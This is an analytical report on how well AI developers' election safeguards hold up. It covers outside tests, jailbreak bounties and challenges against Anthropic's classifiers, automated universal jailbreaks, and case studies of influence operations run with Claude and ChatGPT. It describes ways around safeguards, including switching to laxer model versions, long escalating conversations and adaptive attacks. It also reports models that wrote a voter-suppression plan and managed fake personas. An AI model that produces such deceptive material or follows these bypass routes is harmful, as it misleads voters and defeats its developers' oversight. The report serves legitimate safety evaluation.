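Some refusals were partial. When the researchers asked the video company Runway's tool for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it produced the scene with ordinary mail instead. They gave the picture to Google's Gemini, which added the ballots. Refusals could also depend on the speed setting. A slower version of ChatGPT would make the government memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and would not remove the label, but the faster version removed it on request. Users can therefore get around a safeguard by switching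 to a less strict version or a less strict competing product.

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one of six image generators, OpenAI's, had shown real safety improvements. ChatGPT now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas before it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. OpenAI had also closed the gap between its faster and slower versions. When asked for the government memo, the faster one drew a cartoon and the slower one refused.

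Two companies' safeguards had weakened. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Gemini's images no longer carried a visible watermark. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that Gemini's images had also become more realistic, that an invisible watermark remained, and that the other generators had changed little. An invisible watermark can help investigators with the right software, but it doesn't alert voters who see the image.

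OpenAI's improvement may also be narrower than it sounds. In late October, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested OpenAI's new image generator with false claims about midterm candidates. The generator produced images that spread these claims in 80% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). The Brennan Center's prompts, by contrast, were mostly about fraud and voting procedures. OpenAI's cartoon policy does not clearly cover an embarrassing fake picture of a candidate. The two groups may also have tested different versions of the generator.

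In a similar outside test before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* tested 40 prompts on four popular image tools, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus, and got election disinformation in 41% of cases. That figure isn't comparable with the 2026 results, because the prompts and tools were different, but it suggests that image generators have been a weak point for at least two years.

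*The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) argues that tests of six popular models show how easily people can bypass their election safeguards. This seems fair for images, but it is too sweeping for text, since most of the chatbots refused to write the 100 prompts.

The Brennan Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published the study. Norden told Hendrix in August that the companies had so far been receptive to talking, and that no AI company had consulted the center before then. OpenAI's changes by October are the clearest improvement since, though it is unclear whether the study prompted them.

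### An election manipulation plan from Claude

Anthropic's model failed an outside test that same month. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting in the midterms. An anonymous source alerted Transformer to the weakness, and its staff then obtained a similar result from a separate account. The conversation ran to nearly 50,000 words over several days. Transformer withheld the exact prompts so that others could not easily repeat the result.

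The plan was for a multimillion-dollar social media operation. It included invented personas, thousands of commenting accounts, target cities, sample posts, staffing needs and an estimate of how likely the operation was to be discovered. Many of the posts would have expressed real frustration about the cost of living, and Claude described the approach as "curation" rather than disinformation. Anthropic bans fake personas whether or not the posts are disinformation.

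An Anthropic spokesperson responded, correctly, that the company's rules don't allow people to abuse elections with Claude, for example through deceptive campaigns, but this doesn't explain why the safeguards failed. Stokel-Walker noted that the April scores of 94% and 90% were for the newer Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, so they are not directly comparable. However, paying users could still choose Opus 4.6, so the weakness still mattered.

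Transformer used a live account, so the test presumably included the system prompt and whatever classifiers Anthropic was running. In this respect it was more realistic than the April tests. Even if monitoring had flagged the conversation later, Transformer's staff would already have had the document.

The report is weaker evidence of how much harm the plan could do. Nobody tried to carry it out, and Claude's confidence doesn't show that the operation would be hard to detect. Anyone with several million dollars to spend on such a campaign could hire people who know how to run one. The plan would be more worrying if the same model then wrote the posts and operated the accounts, but Transformer did not report testing this.

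### Why high scores and these failures can both be true

None of the outside results contradicts Anthropic's score of 100%, which is for Opus 4.7's written responses to single prompts. The most striking failures that the Brennan Center found involved images, mostly from other companies' products, and Claude Opus 5, for example, produces only text. Even excellent safeguards for a developer's text model don't affect images that people make elsewhere.

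The results also depend on how each group defines failure. Anthropic counts responses that are inappropriate under its own policy. The Brennan Center looked at whether a user could end up with convincing fake material, so it counted a chatbot's advice on making a fake look real as a step toward that outcome. Out of context, much of that advice could pass for ordinary help with writing or design, so a company might reasonably score it as appropriate.

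Conversation length probably explains a lot of Transformer's result. In a conversation of 50,000 words, unlike in a single prompt, each request can go slightly further than the last, and the model's own earlier answers become part of its input. Michael Tchuindjang, a researcher at UWE Bristol who studies jailbreaks, told Stokel-Walker that "the conversation itself can become the attack surface". Anthropic tests for this with simulated conversations, and the models' scores dropped in them, but the company has not published how long those conversations were.

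Persistence matters as well. If a model fails in a share f of conversations, and a user starts n separate ones, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At Opus 4.7's failure rate of 6%, ten conversations would give a 46% chance of at least one failure, and at Sonnet 4.6's 10%, the chance would be 65%. These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If the model always fails in the same few scenarios, only users who find those scenarios will succeed, and they can do so every time.

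A developer's score is an average over the whole test, whereas outsiders usually look for a failure and report it when they find one. Transformer started from a tip that a weakness existed, so its result shows that the failure is possible but not how often other users would run into it. None of these tests measures how common the abuse is. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) says that misuse "remained rare" in practice.

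The average is more useful for predicting what happens when a volunteer asks Claude one questionable thing about an opponent. For an organized group, it matters more how much time and money the first success takes and whether the method keeps working. If the developer stores conversations, each failed attempt also leaves a record, so a group that needs 50 tries gives the developer 50 chances to notice the account.

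## How jailbreaks are searched for, and what the searches found

A fixed set of test prompts can't adapt to a refusal the way an attacker can, so developers also have people and programs attack their systems. Almost all published results come from questions about weapons, mostly chemical and biological, and the newest come from cybersecurity.

### Automated attack sets

The cheapest search is automated and needs no participants or rewards. A program rewrites prohibited questions in the style of known jailbreaks and sends them to the model. Another model grades the answers, and the developer can add successful attacks to the classifier's training data.

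Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 such prompts to test the first Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against weapons-related requests. The classifiers cut the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would have got past the model's own training.

Later versions scored higher. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports that pre-release classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. They also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks that people had written during an earlier bounty.

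Such a set contains only attacks somebody has already thought of. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on it can end up with a classifier that performs well on the test but not on much else. Programs that adjust their attacks are a harder test. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used several kinds of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its 7,826 harmful requests covered ten categories of harm, so this is one of the few recent results not mainly about weapons or hacking.

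The models resisted most of the attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, reports that disguising a request in a fixed way hardly ever worked, while attacks that adapted after each failure worked best. The strongest of these adaptive attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 on at least 11% of the requests.

### The first bounty

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses. AI developers' bounties had mostly ignored jailbreaks, and many explicitly excluded them, Anthropic's Michael Sellitto told Axios in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty program, run through the bounty management company HackerOne, to test a safeguard it had not yet released. The safeguard turned out to be a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers.

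Anthropic invited 405 people and counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for jailbreaks over two months. Anthropic gave them ten prohibited weapons-related questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one.

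The prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical. Its high refusal rate also made it easier to defend against jailbreaks.

### The public challenge

Anthropic then improved the classifiers and let anyone attack them from February 3 to February 10, 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from an unguarded model, and participants saw whether theirs was detailed enough to pass. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

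According to Anthropic, 13,960 people tried the challenge. The more often quoted figure of 339 includes only those who passed at least the first question. These 339 spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats.

For five days nobody passed all eight levels. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants did, one of them a team of two. The team had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another participant's method borderline because the participant had to supply part of the last answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two got answers to every question, but neither had a method general enough to count as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

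Anthropic later estimated that each of them had needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Getting the eighth answer after the first seven took at least three more hours. The jailbroken answers were also less complete than an unguarded model's. Their average scores on the eight questions added up to about 69% of the unguarded model's total. But participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so they might have got more detail if they had kept trying.

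The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker has no grader and would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would normally investigate users who kept triggering them. But a real attacker could take much longer than a week.

### Which search produced the universal jailbreak

Anthropic appears to have given conflicting accounts of its bug bounty program. In February 2025, it wrote that the bounty produced no universal jailbreaks and that the public challenge produced one. In January 2026, it wrote that it had run a bug bounty program "in which one universal jailbreak was found".

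The earlier account is more detailed and almost certainly right. The later one probably uses "bug bounty" loosely for the challenge, which also offered cash and posted its conditions on HackerOne. Sharma and colleagues also correctly say in their abstract that nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours, but that claim applies to the prototype and predates the challenge.

Anthropic kept running bounties after the challenge, and Cunningham and colleagues report that participants found five more universal jailbreaks in systems that preceded the final design.

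### Results for the successor

For these later bounties, Anthropic gave participants eight weapons-related questions and offered a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Participants who got answers to only some questions earned less. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to more than five questions, and the table counts it as universal if it got passing answers to all eight.

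| System | Queries from red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe, followed by probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row shows the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, which participants attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. It has the lowest rate in the table, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the final system were as weak as the one in the first row, participants would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time.

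The comparison is also rough because the conditions changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and paid more for universal methods. These changes should have made the search more effective, so the final system may be better than it looks from the raw numbers.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on requiring a jailbreak to work on all eight target questions. Early in their paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak less strictly, as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions in a subject. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system worked on at least six of the eight, so it seems to meet that definition.

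### What hours without a find can show

Suppose people of a certain skill find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

For T = 1,736, this falls to 5% when r is about one per 580 hours, so the result is good evidence that similar people would need more than about 580 hours on average. Ten of them working full time would put in 580 hours in about a week and a half. That much work is a real obstacle for a lone amateur but a modest one for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

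The calculation wrongly treats everyone's hours as equal. Participants in the bounty for the cascade in the third row sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but this measured only how hard the system was for them to break. Experts working outside the bounty later found universal jailbreaks, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

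Developers also invite specialist organizations to search for jailbreaks, usually before a release. Anthropic has used the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and private groups such as Gray Swan, Haize Labs and FAR.AI. These testers share their findings with the developer, which can fix the problems before the public has access. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's team has found successful jailbreaks for every model it has tested.

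### Why single requests still get through

A universal jailbreak is the main worry for weapons because Anthropic assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. Someone who gets one answer and then has to find another jailbreak for the next question is still a long way from a weapon, so Anthropic can tolerate some failures on single questions.

The gap can be large. In the public challenge, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first level, but only four got past them on all eight. On average, a little over half of those who passed one level passed the next. Likewise, the prototype that nobody beat in the first bounty blocked only 93.1% of the successful human-written attacks that Anthropic later used as a test set.

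Election abuse often needs far fewer than eight answers. Someone who wants to write a fake notice about a polling place or register a deceptive domain needs only one success. A network of fake accounts needs thousands of posts, but writing each one is much the same task, so a jailbreak that works reliably on that task is enough.

Jailbreaks also tend to make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 25%. This loss of capability protects more against misuse such as chemical procedures, which an error can ruin, than against fake comments on a zoning proposal, which can contain weak reasoning and still pass for real ones.

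### Finds since January 2026

In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first fully automated attack known to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. It worked on biological misuse questions, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have met the standard for its bounty. UK AISI didn't specify in its announcement which version it attacked, so it is unclear whether the attack ended the successor's record. An automated attack also succeeded against the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.

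The attack on Anthropic's system took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330 to run, but the researchers had spent months developing it. They also used accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account would set off so many flags that the developer would probably close it long before the attack succeeded. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, since improving the classifier alone may not be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added defenses against the attack.

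The other major finds involved cybersecurity. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it said that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the total at thousands of hours, including government and private testers.

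Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone. The method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

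Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. She seems to be right about the technical danger, but the discovery showed that outsiders could find a narrow jailbreak within days even after thousands of hours of searching had turned up no universal one.

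People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered another case from the same week, in which Anthropic refused to recognize a hacker's result as a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes harmful jailbreaks from minor ones, which unlock requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. On June 30 it classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

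Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It runs from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. This rule is sensible for hacking but would suit elections poorly, because most election abuses can already be done with weaker models and do their damage through volume.

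UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours of testing, CybersecAsia reports, and OpenAI added more detection systems to GPT-5.6.

### From a report to a fix

Jailbreaks also circulate outside these programs. Anthropic pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks related to weapons. They also look for stolen credentials, especially from organizations that Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers. Slower and more powerful classifiers search stored traffic for jailbreaks already in use.

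Anthropic (2025) also began accepting reports from members of the public who come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or forums. The rules of its separate security bounty list an email address for reporting other jailbreaks, and Anthropic asks that these reports include enough detail to reproduce the problem.

How quickly Anthropic responds to a jailbreak depends on whether the method is public, how well it works, what a fix would cost, and how much it would inconvenience honest users. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. If an attack exposes a basic weakness in the design, a fix may take weeks or months.

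The fast method starts with a few examples of the new jailbreak. A language model writes many variations of them, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on these variations. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split in half by date. Training on variations of the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Both halves came from the same red-teaming, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new kind of attack would.

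Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. It also blocked harmless material more often, with false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic responded similarly to the Amazon report, training a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted its controls on June 30. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic said it was setting up a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

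Even when a jailbreak is fixed quickly, people can use it until the fix arrives. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for weapons questions would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. That may be tolerable when the threat is a weapons project that needs weeks of help, but less so when it is election abuse just before a vote.

### What the standing bounties cover

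Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but only for jailbreaks that work on questions about biological threats. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may not publish what they find without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, so outsiders rely largely on the company's account of the results.

Anthropic also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne. Its guide to the cyber classifiers excludes getting past anti-bot checks, as well as the malware-free fraud and automated purchases already mentioned, so a method for opening fake accounts or buying deceptive domains would probably fall outside this program too. Anthropic's security bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks.

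OpenAI's closest equivalent is a public safety bounty, which is broader in some ways. The program rewards reports of agents taking harmful actions and of ways to evade bans or anti-automation controls (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500. A method that let banned operators of fake accounts return to ChatGPT would qualify, and a flaw that caused an agent to register deceptive domains might. But the program excludes jailbreaks, so it would probably not pay someone for getting ChatGPT to generate a hundred fictitious voters.

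OpenAI pays for jailbreaks in occasional private campaigns. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions, and was open only to vetted participants who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

None of these standing programs mentions elections, social media posting, domain registration or government websites. Someone who finds a way to make Claude plan a voter suppression campaign can email Anthropic, but Anthropic advertises no reward for this. The person who found the weakness behind the 11-page plan went to journalists at Transformer, though nobody has said whether money influenced that choice.

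Weapons come first in jailbreak bounties mainly because the possible harm is so much greater. Answers about weapons are also easier to judge, since a grader can check a chemical procedure against a list of necessary details. A post praising a candidate rarely shows whether it is deceptive, so a bounty for election abuse would have to state the deceptive purpose in each task and check what the agent did. Anthropic already does both in its tests on a simulated social media platform, and could presumably let outsiders attack the same setup.

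## What developers have seen in real use

Bounties test how hard a system is to break, but they don't measure how many customers try to misuse it. Developers track actual misuse by counting conversations and enforcement actions, and by writing case studies of organized operations they have found and stopped. Much of this evidence is about elections and social media, unlike most published work on jailbreaks.

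### How much use concerns elections

In 2024, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of Claude use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. About two-thirds of the election conversations that Anthropic examined with Clio asked for explanations or analysis of political systems, policies, current events or data such as voting patterns. Fewer asked for translations of election information or teaching material about democracy.

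The 2026 figures come from the consumer app. In October, Anthropic reported that 0.51% of US conversations in a one-week sample were election-related. A month after Election Day, November 3, it reported that more than 5% of US conversations that day were about elections or voting, and about 10% touched on politics more broadly.

| Period | Use covered | Election share |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 overall | All Claude products | Under 0.5% |
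| Weeks before the 2024 US vote | All Claude products | Just over 1% |
| One week, published October 2026 | US conversations on the consumer app | 0.51% |
| Election Day 2026 | US conversations on the consumer app | Over 5% |

The 2024 and 2026 figures are not directly comparable. The 2024 shares include businesses' automated work, which probably lowers them, since tasks such as sorting invoices rarely involve voting. The two 2026 figures both cover American consumers, so the tenfold rise between them is more likely to be real. The rise also means that election traffic peaks when a false post about polling hours would do the most damage and reviewers would have the least time to catch it.

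Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In the October sample, only about 0.01% of US conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Anthropic found that such requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures, which voters usually know less about. In *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, Free Systems also concluded that users get information from Claude, not recommendations, and seek more of it near elections. Free Systems did its own analysis but used data released by Anthropic, so it is only a partial check.

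### A violation rate based on about five conversations

In the October sample of 250,000 conversations, requests that broke Anthropic's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, or about five if that percentage covers the whole sample. The other percentages in the same analysis cover only US conversations. If this one does too, the count is smaller.

Five cases are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose samples of this size contain λ violations on average, and the violations occur independently. The chance of finding exactly k is then

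e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

Finding five violations is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average of about 1.6 to 11.7. The true rate could therefore be between 0.0006% and 0.005%, or 65 to 470 violations in ten million conversations.

Even the upper figure is low, so the sample is decent evidence that openly prohibited election requests are rare on the consumer app. It is of little use for tracking changes. If a later sample of the same size contained ten violations, the apparent doubling from five could easily be chance, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

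If both percentages have the same denominator, roughly one election conversation in 250 broke the rules. Had that ratio held on Election Day, violations would have made up about 0.02% of all conversations, ten times the October rate. Anthropic could still have fairly called misuse rare, as it did in its December review, but its reviewers would have had ten times as many cases for the same amount of traffic.

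The estimate covers only violations recognizable from a single conversation, so it leaves out deception that is visible only across many accounts. An operator whose software calls Claude through the API would probably not appear in figures for the consumer app. The language model that sorts the conversations also makes mistakes, and with so few cases, a handful of mistakes could change the rate considerably.

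In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR research their own questions using data from roughly 250,000 conversations. It agreed to review their work only for matters such as privacy, confidential information and accuracy. An outside group could in principle check the violation rate under the same arrangement, ideally with a much larger sample.

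### What the hundred enforcement actions were for

Many of the roughly 100 election-related enforcement actions in 2024 probably did not involve attempts to manipulate elections. Anthropic said the violations were mainly political campaigning, which its rules then prohibited even when it was honest. A volunteer who kept asking for help with a leaflet could have received a warning that year for something Anthropic now allows.

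The rule change also means the two elections can't be compared. In 2024, Anthropic described the share of election conversations that broke its rules only as "a small proportion", and that share included campaigning. The 0.002% figure for 2026 reflects narrower rules, so the rate could have fallen even if users' behavior hadn't changed.

Enforcement counts also depend on how hard a company looks and how much proof it requires. Rijo noted that Anthropic's policy has allowed it to act on a suspicion since November 12, 2026, so later totals may rise for that reason alone. Counts can also greatly understate the effect of an action against one account, because a single customer may be running a hundred fake personas.

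### A service that let Claude manage its fake accounts

In early 2025, Anthropic found a customer running a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation with more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X, according to its report *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). The operation's clients were in several countries, all outside the United States, and had different political aims. The messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm a link to any government.

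The operator had Claude create a persona for each account, with its own political leanings, and keep it consistent across platforms. Claude also wrote replies in the appropriate languages, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting pictures. In the newest element of the operation, Claude decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore the posts it came across from real people.

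A single decision of this kind would look harmless to a classifier, because a novelist or a company testing its software could also ask "Should this person like this post?" The operator also probably didn't need Claude to operate a browser, because Claude could return the decision as text and ordinary software could then click "like". The limits Anthropic placed on computer use in October 2024 might therefore never have applied.

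The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though this measures the operation's activity and not how many people it persuaded. None of its posts went viral. The operator seems to have preferred this, promoting moderate political views over a long period instead of seeking sudden attention.

Anthropic says that Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers together let it detect, investigate and ban the accounts in this case and the others it published at the same time. It describes its threat intelligence work as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses. The case is good evidence that monitoring across conversations can find a network of fake accounts, though the safeguards did not stop this one from growing to more than 100 accounts before it was found.

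### Fake news sites and political products in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on September 10, 2026, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Influence operations take up about 40 pages. The users in the report's cases included state propaganda institutions, suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors, criminals and politically motivated individuals.

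One network used Claude for around 70 fake news outlets and also had more than 250 accounts that posted comments. *Manipulação política antes das eleições?* (Batista, 2026), published six days before the first round of Brazil's general election, reports that the sites published 8,913 articles, or about 127 each, and that Brazilians were among the intended readers. The number of articles may have little to do with how many people read them. Anthropic could close the network's Claude accounts, but it cannot take the websites offline.

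The network also shows why a violation rate from one week can mislead. If each article took one conversation, the network alone would account for as many violations as you would expect in about 450 million conversations at a rate of 0.002%. Because abuse on this scale comes in large clumps, a sample might include dozens of conversations from one operation or none. The real uncertainty is therefore greater than the calculation for five independent cases suggests.

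In another case, a company based in Turkey used Claude in an election influence operation in Malaysia that involved creating fake accounts to support politicians, fabricating news and smearing rivals, according to Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026). Koh's *Turkish firm offered AI-driven 'political ops' tool targeting Malaysia, Anthropic finds* (2026) reported that the company offered an AI-driven "political ops" tool. A firm that sells such a tool can do more damage than one that runs a single campaign, since each buyer can start a campaign of their own. But the AI developer also has an earlier chance to intervene, because the firm has to build the tool before anyone can use it.

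The article *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), based partly on Anthropic's report, describes Iranian state propagandists who had Claude write guiding principles for their influence work and help plan the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to mass-produce articles.

Almost all the cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, appeared in only one case, which involved illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). This fits the idea that everyday deception doesn't require an unusually capable model, but the evidence is weak because Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was available for less than three months of the period.

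### A Russian think tank and seven invented journalists

OpenAI published two detailed cases on October 8, 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. A false front is an organization or person that looks independent but belongs to the operation. OpenAI named the Russian case "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian group ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented person named Mia Clark. They recruited real people in Latin America, who apparently did their research in good faith, unaware of the Russian connection. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published seems to have been these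 employees' own work.

The group's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of its work seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators used ChatGPT to produce forged "leaks" and scripts for audio clips, some of which appeared online. A few of the false claims drew enough attention that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

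But OpenAI found that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, it did not see them creating campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A classifier that looks for campaign content would have missed most of this use. Public relations firms routinely write memos telling a manager how many newspapers picked up a story, and no rule against deceptive posts clearly covers such memos.

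The memos were nevertheless very useful to investigators because they described the operation's methods and claimed results, which investigators could not have learned from the public posts alone. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the findings revealed more about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Blocking the memos immediately might have prevented little harm and lost this information.

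Operators also exaggerate to their bosses. They took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims "cannot be taken at face value". At least one claim has some outside support. In one report, the operators said that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, in a message that appeared to come from the regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles resent. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

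The Iranian group used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors under seven invented bylines. OpenAI identified almost 100 articles that roughly a dozen outlets had published or republished. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The group also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

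OpenAI rated both operations on the IO Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The scale measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Roughly, an operation reaches Category 4 when mainstream media pick up its material and Category 5 when prominent people amplify it. OpenAI rated the Iranian articles a 4 and the comments a 2. It rated the Russian operation a 5, the first it has disrupted at that level.

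OpenAI did not stop either operation early. The earliest Iranian article it found dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026, the month of the announcement. The group placed articles for more than a year, though it may not have used ChatGPT the whole time. Both groups used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and the operators in Russia used them to get around OpenAI's ban on access from there.

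OpenAI said both groups resembled influence operations from before the AI age and used AI to make parts of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Both can be true, because even a group following a decades-old plan gains much more from a model if its staff write poor English than if it employs native speakers.

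### What case studies can show

Case studies prove that an abuse has happened and often explain how. They do not show how common it is, because a company can publish only the cases it finds. OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. If it finds a share d of all such operations on its models, the total is

30 / d

If the 30 operations OpenAI detected were 90% of the total, there were about 33 and it missed three; if they were 10%, there were 300 and it missed 270. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which is closer to the truth, and OpenAI probably cannot either.

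The companies also choose which cases to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified. In 2025, it chose cases that clearly illustrated new trends. This makes sense if the purpose is to warn other companies, but it makes the reports a poor guide to ordinary abuse. For example, a local campaign worker running six fake accounts would not be novel or notable, though such cases might be far more common than those involving an Iranian propaganda office.

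Companies may also prefer to publicize cases they handled well. In each Anthropic and OpenAI case described here, the company disrupted the activity. But the reports also show that prohibited uses got past the safeguards, sometimes for a long time, and they give enough detail for journalists to look for the fake sites and articles themselves.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that the groups behind these operations typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts and seldom stay on one platform. The operators of "Stop News", a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2024, later made videos with other companies' AI tools, though OpenAI could not confirm which ones.

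The operators of "Stop News" tried to use OpenAI's models again after the company exposed the campaign, according to OpenAI (2025). They generated posts and material for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets as before. The activity appeared consistent with a marketing company running the operation, and such a company could probably open new accounts easily. Bans make an operation harder to run, but a count of banned accounts can include the same people several times.

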